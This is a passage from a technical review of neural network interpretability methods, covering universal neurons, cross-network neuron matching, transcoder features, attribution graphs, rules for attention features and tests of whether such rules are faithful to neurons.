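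The medium-sized model has 98,304 neurons. With so many candidates, even a neuron without a real counterpart will have a best match well above zero. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also replaced each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of its neurons, and searched for the best match among these. They score a neuron by its excess correlation:

excess = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

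They call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5. The medium-sized model had 1,253 universal neurons, or 1.3% of its neurons. The share was 4.2% in the small model and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

The excess measures whether individual neurons line up, which is narrower than whether both networks contain the same information. The 1–4% figure therefore doesn't mean that the networks share only 1–4% of what they compute. A neuron whose best partner has a correlation of 0.7 and whose best random mixture reaches 0.3 has an excess of 0.4, so it doesn't count, although its partner is fairly good. A neuron whose counterpart is a group of neurons may not count either.

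The share also depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is no principled choice. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on the small model at three points in training, with 5 million tokens:

| Threshold for excess correlation | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
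| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of universal neurons by almost five. Training time matters much less. Most of the universal neurons had already appeared a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one (over 90% in the last two layers).

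Universal neurons are unusual in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues found that they are mostly inactive but occasionally have very high activations, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Most have clear interpretations. Many respond to a particular word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet there is a universal neuron that is most active on that letter. Others are active after a comma, at certain positions in the text, on plurals or negations, or in medical texts. So the neurons that are easiest to explain by comparison with other networks also tend to be the easiest to explain by their inputs, and the comparison may be least needed for them.

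Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They write that zeroing all non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 can do without about 94% of these neurons, which is hard to believe. They may have zeroed a smaller control group, but we can't interpret the comparison without knowing its size.

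### Different designs and larger models

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights are the easiest case. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares eight image models that also differ in design and purpose. Five of them analyse images, of which one learned from class labels, one from text that accompanies images, and three from images alone. The other three generate images. A generator is easy to compare with another model on the same image, because its activations while it makes the image can be compared with the other model's activations when it analyses that image.

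The method resizes the two models' activation maps to the same dimensions and correlates them across all positions in 1,600 generated images. It keeps a pair of neurons only if each is among the other's five best matches. To find neurons common to several models, it keeps the generator's neurons that have a partner in every model, then groups near-duplicates. This typically leaves around 50 shared concepts. For images of tench, a fish often shown held by an angler, these concepts include the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and shading and contours.

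The matches are good enough to control a generator. Adjusting a cat generator's input until its matched neurons have the same activation maps as their counterparts in a model given an image of a dog makes it produce a cat in the dog's pose. In a test on 5,000 photographs, adding the matched neurons as a guide also made a generator's reconstructions more accurate, although measuring how much the matching itself contributes would require a comparison with randomly paired neurons.

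Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of this method to much larger models. They keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's single best match. Their language models come from four families and have between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. They matched models of similar size from different families, using about 10 million tokens, and fitted the formula

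number of matched neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the results for image models with up to 5 billion parameters were similar. With an exponent in this range, larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all neurons. If the number of neurons grew 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million, the number of matched neurons would grow 7-fold with an exponent of 0.5 and 15-fold with 0.7, so their share would fall to between 14% and 31% of what it was.

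This helps answer a question Gurnee and colleagues left open. The share of universal neurons was lower in their medium-sized model, but they had too few models to tell whether such neurons become rarer as models grow.

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for neurons. A network has more useful things to represent than neurons. The most important things each get their own neuron, and because they are important in every network, these neurons recur. The rest share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. As networks grow, more things get their own neuron, but the number of things that share neurons grows faster. The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, and Dravid and colleagues report that they do.

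The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so it can return pairs even for unrelated networks. The two neurons with the highest correlation overall are always each other's best match. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual best match. Dravid and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained networks, where they found few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. The growth also disappeared when they gave two trained networks mismatched inputs.

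Near-duplicates could distort the trend in the other direction. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons within the same network that respond to nearly the same thing. If three neurons in one network share a best match in another, the rule keeps at most one of them. If larger models have more near-duplicates, the rule would make the share of matched neurons fall faster than the share with a good partner.

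If many neurons each represent several things, in combinations that differ between networks, it may be better to match features than neurons. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues (2025), who learned features for several language models separately and found significant alignment between them. A crosscoder avoids the matching step. It is an auxiliary model that learns features from the activations of two or more networks together, so one feature can have a direction in each network. But what counts as a feature then depends on the crosscoder, so a feature that two networks seem to share may partly reflect how the crosscoder was trained.

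### Rules between networks

Correlation and sparse regression relate neurons by straight lines or weighted sums. Rules can also express that a neuron is active when two neurons in another network are both active, or when either is. Mihelčić and colleagues used ExItNeRdoM to find such rules between the last hidden layers of different networks. They first compared three convolutional networks for handwritten digits, with two to four hidden layers. They then compared four ResNets, a common type of image network, that differ only in their random initialisation. These sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Finally, they compared BERT with a smaller version of it, both of which sort news articles.

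| Networks | Neurons | ExItNeRdoM (alone / in groups) | Average Jaccard index | GCLUS-RM (alone / in groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit networks | 768 | 681 / 768 | 0.48 | 18 / 496 |
| Four ResNets | 2,048 | 1,438 / 2,040 | 0.39 | 4 / 233 |
| BERT and small BERT | 1,024 | 1,020 / 1,024 | 0.78 | 16 / 267 |

"Alone" means that the neuron is the only one from its own network in the redescription. The rules from the other networks may contain several neurons, so the 681 neurons may not each have a single counterpart. However, a neuron counts only if it has a match in every other network, which is stricter than requiring a match in one.

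We can't conclude from the average indices that the two BERT models are more alike than the ResNets, because each extra network can only lower the index. The averages for the digit networks and the ResNets are no higher than very broad, unrelated rules could produce. If each rule is true of 80% of the images, three unrelated rules have an index of about 0.52 and four have 0.41. As we saw, the p-value test does little to exclude such rules. Mihelčić and colleagues don't report how broad their rules were, so we don't know how many of the 681 and 1,438 neurons match only through such broad rules.

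For the digit networks, 24,490 of about 100,000 redescriptions passed stricter tests, as did 8,869 of about 184,000 for the ResNets. These redescriptions have an index above 0.6 on the images used to train the networks, are true of at most half the images, and favour some classes over others. Chance can't easily produce this combination, so there are clearly many real matches, although we don't know how many different neurons they involve.

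The result for BERT is less surprising, because even ReReMi, a general-purpose program, finds very close matches between these two models. It described 427 of the 1,024 neurons individually, with an average index of 0.93, although it found no redescriptions between BERT and the words in the articles.

### A neuron for the digit 1

One redescription links a single neuron in the first digit network to groups in the other two:

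| Network | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuron 140 is not between −9.72 and 0.4 |
| 2 | Neuron 203 is between −1.69 and 0.8, neuron 9 between −1.67 and 3.55, neuron 157 between −1.91 and 0.62, neuron 181 between −1.05 and 1.88, and neuron 234 between 0.79 and 2.88 |
| 3 | One of three combinations holds, with nine different neurons in total |

The first rule probably just means that neuron 140 is above 0.4. All three rules are true of 1,101 test images and the index is 0.97, so only about 34 test images satisfy some of the rules but not all. On the training images, the index is 0.95. All three rules are true of 6,384 training images. Two of these show an 8, and the other 6,382 show a 1, which is about 95% of the ones in the training data.

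So one neuron in the first network separates ones from other digits about as well as a combination of five neurons in the second. But we can't tell whether all five are needed. The intervals for neurons 9 and 181 are wide, and neuron 234 might do most of the separating. If it did, the second network would have a single counterpart to neuron 140. We could check this by again deleting the other conditions one at a time.

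This redescription shows that the groups pick out nearly the same images, which is weaker than Mihelčić and colleagues' claim that it "proves" the groups have identical function. All three networks recognise digits with about 99% accuracy, so each must separate ones from other digits somewhere near its output. Any neurons that do so will match, even if they compute the result differently.

The ResNets have both kinds of counterpart. For ships, a single neuron is enough in three of the networks (380 in the first, 47 in the second and 85 in the third), but the fourth needs a combination of three neurons. All four rules are true of 4,119 training images, of which 4,103 show ships. The index is 0.63, and it must be at least as high for just the three single neurons, because removing a network can't lower it. Of the published examples, this is the closest to a one-to-one match across several networks,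 though about 2,400 images satisfy some of the four rules but not all.

In the second network, neuron 396 alone picks out cars and neuron 45 alone picks out trucks. In the first network, the rules for both classes require neuron 24 to be active. Neuron 477 must be below 0.78 for cars and above 0.60 for trucks, and the rule for cars also contains neuron 273. Neuron 24 seems to be active for road vehicles in general, and neuron 477 seems to help tell them apart. If so, no single neuron in the first network corresponds to neuron 45, and neither neuron 396 nor neuron 45 corresponds to neuron 24. A method that looks only for pairs might report two mismatches and miss that both networks separate the same two classes. However, neuron 273 might identify cars by itself, so this interpretation needs the same check as the digit example.

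### Comparison with untrained networks

A search through so many possible rules could find matches between any two networks. To check this, Mihelčić and colleagues compared ten pairs of trained networks with the same ten pairs before training, when their weights were still random. They did this for three tasks: diagnosing dementia (24 neurons per network), diagnosing breast cancer (64), and classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs (512). They allowed only "and" in the rules and counted the neurons that had at least one redescription with an index of 0.8 or more.

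For all three tasks, the program described significantly more neurons in the trained pairs, both alone and in groups. Mihelčić and colleagues report only p-values, all around 0.00009. With ten pairs on each side, that is about the lowest value a common version of their test can give. Nearly every trained pair must therefore have had more described neurons than every untrained pair, but we don't know how many more.

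The control also uses much stricter settings than the comparisons between the digit networks and the ResNets, which accepted an index of 0.3 and allowed "or" and "not". We therefore can't tell from it how many of the 681 or 1,438 neurons would have had a description if those networks had been untrained. Rerunning the control with the looser settings would let us find out. Since only the trained networks can recognise the classes, the difference may come largely from the labels they share.

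Mihelčić and colleagues also checked whether the number of described neurons agrees with two established scores for the similarity of whole layers. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. If one layer has similar activations for two images, does the other layer as well? For the simplest version, which Mihelčić and colleagues used, we can calculate the score from the covariances between neurons:

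CKA = Σ cov(x, y)² / √(Σ cov(x, x′)² × Σ cov(y, y′)²)

Here x and x′ are neurons in one layer, y and y′ are neurons in the other, and each sum runs over all pairs. The score is between 0 and 1.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each of two layers to the few directions along which its activations vary most. It then finds two weighted sums of these directions, one from each layer, that correlate as strongly as possible. It finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

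CKA and SVCCA can both be high even when few individual neurons match. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons, a and b, with equal variance, and the other layer has the neurons a + b and a − b. Each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other layer is only 0.71, but both CKA and SVCCA are exactly 1. Comparing these scores with the number of matching neurons is therefore informative.

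On the medical tasks, pairs with higher CKA and SVCCA scores also had significantly more individually described neurons. On CIFAR-10, the number of these neurons correlated significantly with SVCCA but not with CKA (p = 0.16). Mihelčić and colleagues suggest that more measurements might resolve this. The two scores must rank the CIFAR-10 pairs quite differently, so there is no single standard of similarity to compare the number of described neurons against.

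The significant results are also hard to interpret because Mihelčić and colleagues give p-values without the correlations. They mention ten measurements. With ten pairs, the lowest p-value, 0.0000016, would require a rank correlation of about 0.97, which would be remarkable for networks that differ only in their random initialization. If they instead combined the ten trained and ten untrained pairs, a correlation of about 0.85 would be enough, but most of it could come from the difference between trained and untrained networks. If every trained pair had both a higher score and more described neurons than every untrained pair, we would expect a rank correlation of about 0.75 even if the two were unrelated within each group.

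## What do weights and interventions add to rules found from activations?

Suppose a neuron z receives the activations of three neurons, a, b and c, each of which is either 0 or 1, and computes

z = max(0, a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 1)

| a | b | c | a + 0.8b − 1.2c − 1 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The other four combinations give even lower sums, so z is active exactly when a and b are on and c is off.

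If a and b are always active together in the recorded data, the rules "a and not c" and "b and not c" both fit perfectly. If a fourth neuron, d, is active on the same inputs as z, the rule "d" also fits perfectly, even though d has no connection to z. A method that favours short rules, as ExplaiNN does, would favour "d".

The weights or an intervention can expose such a coincidence. For example, if a and b are on and c is off, switching b off also switches z off.

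But if c is on, z is already 0, and switching b off has no effect. An intervention therefore reveals b's role only on some inputs. The weights are the same for every input, but they don't show how active a neuron usually is, and a large weight from a neuron that is almost never active hardly matters. Many methods multiply each weight by the neuron's activation on a particular input to get that neuron's contribution to the sum. When z is active, the contributions are 1 from a, 0.8 from b and 0 from c. This correctly excludes d, but it also excludes c, even though turning c on would make z inactive.

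### Reading the weights of a vision network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, and the weights between them. They count a whole filter as one neuron. Where a layer uses 5 × 5 filters, two connected neurons have 25 weights between them, one for each relative position. When the earlier neuron is active at a position, it excites the later neuron if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

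Some neurons in an early layer detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The strong positive weights from a simple curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are arranged along a curve. The later neuron is therefore active when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. A rule such as "simple curve detector 3 is active" can't describe this, because it doesn't include where in the image the pieces are.

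A car detector in a later layer combines neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. Because each position has its own weight, the detector can require the wheels to be below the windows, while the rule "wheel and window" holds for any arrangement.

After this layer, the network represents cars across several neurons that also respond to other things, instead of in a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues call this sharing of neurons superposition, and it makes weights much harder to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links, and we can't tell from the weight which of them the network uses.

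The best evidence for the curve circuit comes from rebuilding it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a new network whose weights the researchers set by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. On artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, its neurons responded much like the originals. The weights they understood are therefore enough to detect curves approximately. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the original neurons also have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and the reconstruction doesn't show that these do nothing.

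Weights also don't solve the problem that neurons come without labels. Olah states in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that we can understand weights only if we understand the neurons they connect. We can understand the curve circuit because people had already worked out what its neurons respond to, during thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

### Groups of neurons in NeurFlow

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automated both the search for important connections and the naming. It describes a neuron by the 50 image patches that excite it most, all cut from images of one class. Removing neurons from the previous layer can change which patches excite it most. *NeurFlow* looks for the set of up to 16 neurons whose removal leaves the fewest of the original 50 patches among the neuron's top patches, and calls these the core concept neurons.

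There are about 4 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 neurons out of 1,000, too many to test, so the researchers score each neuron using integrated gradients. This method raises activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and measures at each step how strongly the later neuron responds to a change in the earlier one. The score is the average response multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation. The 16 neurons with scores furthest from zero become the core.

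Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's 50 patches into clusters and score the connections separately for each cluster, because a neuron can have several meanings. If three core neurons have scores of 6, 3 and −1 for a cluster, their connections to it get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. An earlier neuron can therefore be strongly linked to one meaning of a later neuron and weakly linked to another. They then group core neurons in the same layer that share a similar cluster of patches, and use a language model that can process images to name each group.

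In tests on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, removing the core neurons changed a neuron's top 50 patches more, on average, than removing random sets of the same size, and very few random sets had a larger effect. Removing the core neurons for a class from one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to almost zero, while removing the same number of random neurons made little difference. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy far better than keeping only random ones.

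Random neurons are a weak comparison here, as they are in ExplaiNN's weight-removal test. Keeping only the core may also mean keeping much of an earlier layer, because the core can grow with each step back from the output. A class has 16 core neurons in the last hidden layer, and each of these has 16 in the layer before, so that layer can have up to 256.

Another test is more informative about the connections. Cao and colleagues removed random sets of between 1 and 50 neurons and compared the effect on a later neuron's patches with the sum of the removed neurons' scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in several layers of ResNet50. It declined as the sets grew, as we would expect if neurons work together. In our example, removing either a or b silences z, so removing both has no further effect, but the sum of their scores would predict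 a larger effect.

NeurFlow's groups can also explain mistakes. Cao and colleagues looked at images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as bees and found that most of them strongly activated groups for pink petals or green backgrounds. When they removed these groups, the network's prediction was no longer "bee", while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. Kim and colleagues (2024) had already suspected the petals because the word was common in captions of images that the network classified as bees, but this showed only that petals and the prediction "bee" occur together.

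### Links between features in a language model

Each layer of a language model such as GPT-2 has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the language-model neurons we have discussed, processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. A neuron can therefore influence another one many layers later without going through the neurons in between.

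Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers trace links between features instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use an auxiliary model called a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, and very few of them are active at a time. These units are the features. Training minimises

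(difference between the two outputs)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where a larger λ makes fewer features active. A sparse autoencoder, the more common tool for finding features, has a similar penalty but learns to reproduce its own input. It can therefore show which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the MLP turns some features into others.

Each transcoder feature has a list of input weights, which determine what it reads from the residual stream, and a list of output weights, which determine what it adds. If we ignore attention and any rescaling between layers, the link between two features is

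contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its output weights · the later feature's input weights)

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. Suppose the earlier feature's output weights are (1, 0.5) and the later feature's input weights are (0.6, 0.4). The weight term is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is the same for every input. If the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the later one. If it is inactive, it contributes nothing.

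Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders matched the models at least as closely as sparse autoencoders did, and that their features were at least as easy for people to interpret. But people still have to name the features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to look at the inputs that most activate a feature and then change its activation to check the interpretation.

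### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses such links to map how a model arrives at its next token for a particular prompt. The nodes of this attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the likely outputs. Each edge shows one node's contribution to another. In the paper's "cross-layer" transcoders, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a series of similar features in successive layers.

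The contributions add up exactly only if everything between two features is linear. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, but the attention pattern and normalisation are also nonlinear. The attention pattern determines how much information each token receives from each earlier one, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues record both for the prompt and hold them fixed. A feature's incoming edges then add up to its total input, just as 1, 0.8 and 0 add up to z's input before the constant is added.

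In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter, to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the model attends to, which the graph can't show because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

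The graphs are also incomplete because the transcoder is imperfect. When it replaces all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stays the same for only about half of the prompts, though these exclude tokens the model predicts easily. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes, so the output matches the original model's exactly. These nodes have no incoming edges, so the graphs don't show where this part of the computation comes from. Anthropic's announcement of its software for drawing the graphs, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes them as revealing a model's steps only "(partially)".

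A transcoder may match the model's outputs but compute them differently. Suppose a transcoder imitates our neuron z but reads d instead of b. Its output is correct as long as b and d occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns of such shortcuts and describes a remedy, Jacobian matching, which also penalises a transcoder for responding differently from the model to small changes in the input. In our example, a small increase in b raises z by 0.8 times as much but leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, so the penalty would expose the shortcut.

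Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs with interventions, changing a feature's activity in the original model and observing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree with the graphs, with some deviations.

Each graph describes only one prompt. If c is off on that prompt, it has no edge to z, so the graph doesn't show that c can silence z. Even the weight between two features can change from prompt to prompt if it runs through attention. A short prompt can also produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and edges to make the graph readable. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain.

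### Rules for attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, address what attribution graphs leave out, and their rules apply to all inputs. They studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

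An attention head combines information from the tokens it reads, weighted by how much it attends to each. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and tried to explain the autoencoder's features by features of those tokens.

The simplest rules are skip-grams. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at the word "then" when "If" appeared earlier. Two numbers calculated from the model's weights support this rule. The attention score measures how strongly "then" attends to "If", and the value score measures how much "If" promotes the feature. If both are positive, the rule predicts that the feature is active whenever the two words occur in this order. A feature that responds to several such pairs gets several rules joined by "or".

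The 24,576 input features form about 604 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down to 10,000 by taking the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They then ranked the pairs either by their weights alone or by how much each pair affected the feature on a small set of texts. The ranking that used texts needed fewer rules to find the same share of the feature's activations, but it produced more false alarms.

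Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each head and found that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of them well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules matched them less well. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the inputs that activated a feature most strongly from random inputs that didn't activate it. They concede that such a test rarely includes inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

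Absence rules are more interesting because they correspond to "not c" in our example. One feature is active at "com" if "://" came before, as in a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". "Twitter" draws attention away from "://" without promoting the feature. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and is the only token the head attends to. Adding one distracting token with a score of 3 lowers the share of attention on "://" from 100% to 27%, and adding four lowers it to 8%.

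Lists of a feature's strongest examples rarely reveal such a rule, since they contain only inputs that activate the feature. The weights show which tokens to look for. To confirm that distractors matter, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activate a feature and added up to four copies of its distracting word to the start. The feature's activation fell further with each copy.

It's less clear how common absence rules are. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues put the share at over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another. They also write that most skip-gram features have a possible distractor, and that distractors become more common in later layers. They identify distractors by the pattern of their weights, without testing each one on text. Of the texts they looked at that match a skip-gram, between 5% and 25% also contained the distractor.

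Some features also depend on how many times a token has appeared. One tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. Skip-grams and absence rules cannot express this, because they depend only on whether a token is present. They also use only one feature per token, although attention may depend on several features together, such as a word and its position.

### Descriptions from weights alone

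Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to describe transcoder features without collecting activations from a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, goes through the layers from first to last:

1. Find tokens whose direct connection to the feature is far stronger than that of other tokens.
2. Find features in earlier layers that have an unusually strong connection to it, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
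3. Run each of these tokens through the model by itself, and keep those that activate the feature.

The second step explains a feature by earlier features, much as layer-by-layer rule extraction explains a neuron by the layer before it. This step is sometimes essential. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, one feature in layer 20 is active on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which don't activate it. Its strong link to a feature in layer 18, which responds directly to "all", explains its activity.

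The third step is also needed because many strong weights are misleading. Two features can have a strong connection but never be active together, so the connection has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues had found that this problem, called interference, often makes weights less interpretable than the graph for a single prompt. They tried to correct for it by scaling connections according to how often the two features are active together. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the corrected weights often differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset, which brings back the reliance on co-activation.

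WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A language model rated the descriptions for Gemma about as clear as those based on a feature's strongest examples, or clearer. But the features were more often active on inputs that the WeightLens descriptions didn't cover. One feature is active in plotting code and has a strong link from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates it without context, so WeightLens drops both and keeps an unrelated word, "receptor", which activates it on its own.

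For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens. For each text that activates a feature, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. It then groups texts with similar lists, using the Jaccard index to measure similarity. In Gemma's first layer, features averaged 1.05 groups, so nearly every feature had a single cause. In layer 7, the average was 4.5, so a single rule with "and" would miss most of the ways a typical feature in that layer becomes active.

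Others have since combined weights with interventions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the role of autoencoder features from weights alone and checks its claims by removing features. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead describes each weight by the texts on which removing it changes the model's predictions. In models trained to have few connections, between 12% and 31% of weights had one short description that also held for new texts.

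### Tracing circuits in neurons

A transcoder feature is part of an auxiliary model, so explaining it doesn't directly explain any neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the auxiliary model is often unnecessary. They traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 of them.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". To find the neurons responsible, they first used integrated gradients and then a faster method called RelP. Like the method of Ameisen and colleagues, RelP holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed. It also treats a neuron's activation function as multiplication by a constant calculated for each input. A single backward pass then gives every neuron's contribution.

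To check a circuit, Arora and colleagues set all neurons outside it to their average activations and measure how much of the model's preference remains. Suppose the model normally scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the gap is 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the gap is 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, the circuit accounts for 3.8/4, or 95%, of the preference. They also do the reverse and set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit is complete, the gap should be close to 0.

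Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token where it is used. Sparse autoencoders needed a similar number of features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits in that output were about 100 times larger.

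They then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used RelP to find 257 neurons with high contributions and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups of features that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model. Scaling the activations of each group except "state" changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made it name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

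This is better evidence than co-activation that the neurons play these roles. But Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so we don't know what most of the circuit does.

The links between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 neurons that contributed most and removed the weakest links between them. They needed about 100,000 links to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference, or an average of at least 100 incoming links per neuron. A rule with two or three conditions would leave out nearly all of a neuron's incoming links. The best results came from counting only direct links, not paths through other neurons.

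The problem is worse if we want links that hold for all inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that a graph of all connections between neurons can exceed billions of edges even for a fairly small language model. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora and colleagues, makes the circuits easier to read by automatically grouping neurons with similar patterns of contributions and describing each group. A reader then sees links between groups, as in NeurFlow, but no longer sees which neurons activate a particular neuron.

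## How can one tell whether a rule is faithful to the neuron?

A rule such as "z is active when a and b are" can go wrong in several ways. It may hold only for the inputs on which someone found it. It may hold because a, b and z all respond to the same class of image, or because b accompanies another neuron that z does depend on. Different tests catch different errors:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
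|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new data | The rule predicts the neuron on similar inputs | A shared cause, such as the class |
| Significance | The overlap is not luck | A shared cause, or a match that is real but weak |
| Fidelity of the assembled rules | Together, the rules reproduce the network's answers | Wrong rules for hidden neurons |
| Intervention | The neuron depends on the neurons in the rule | Dependence that appears only on other inputs |
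| Proof | The rule has no exceptions | Whether the neuron uses the neurons in the rule |

### Agreement on new data

The simplest test is to apply the rule to inputs that weren't used to find it. This needs more care when we choose among many rules, because some will score well by chance. Suppose 1,000 rules all have a true Jaccard index of 0.5, and measurement error typically shifts the result by 0.05 in either direction. About 23 of them will score above 0.6, averaging 0.62, but on new data those same rules will average about 0.5.

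Oikarinen and Weng therefore divide their images into three parts, using 70% to fit an explanation, 10% to choose settings and 20% only for the final score. Mihelčić and colleagues selected and checked their examples on the same data, so they had no unused data left for a final score.

Rules over neurons are easier to test than explanations in words, because a computer can check directly whether "neuron 9 is below 0.485" is true. Testing an explanation such as "snow" requires judging whether each new image contains snow. Oikarinen and Weng use a model that matches images with text to make this judgment. It is a different model from the one that helped write the explanations, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

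New data of the same kind will usually contain the same coincidences. If two neurons are always active together, looking for inputs that activate only one of them is more informative than testing the rule on more of the same data.

### When the class is the only link

Suppose 1,000 images belong to ten classes of 100 each, and one of the classes is dogs. Two neurons are each active on 95% of the dogs and on 0.5% of the other images. Apart from this they have nothing to do with each other, so within any class, knowing whether one is active tells us nothing about the other. On average, we would expect:

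| | Dogs | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 90.25 | 0.02 | 90.3 |
| Only the first active | 4.75 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| Only the second active | 4.75 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| Neither active | 0.25 | 891 | 891.3 |

The Jaccard index is 90.3/(90.3 + 9.2 + 9.2), or 0.83. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on 99.5 images would overlap on about ten, and the p-value for the observed overlap is around 10⁻⁵⁴. The match would also hold on new images. The match therefore passes the tests of agreement and significance, although the only link between the neurons is that both respond to dogs.

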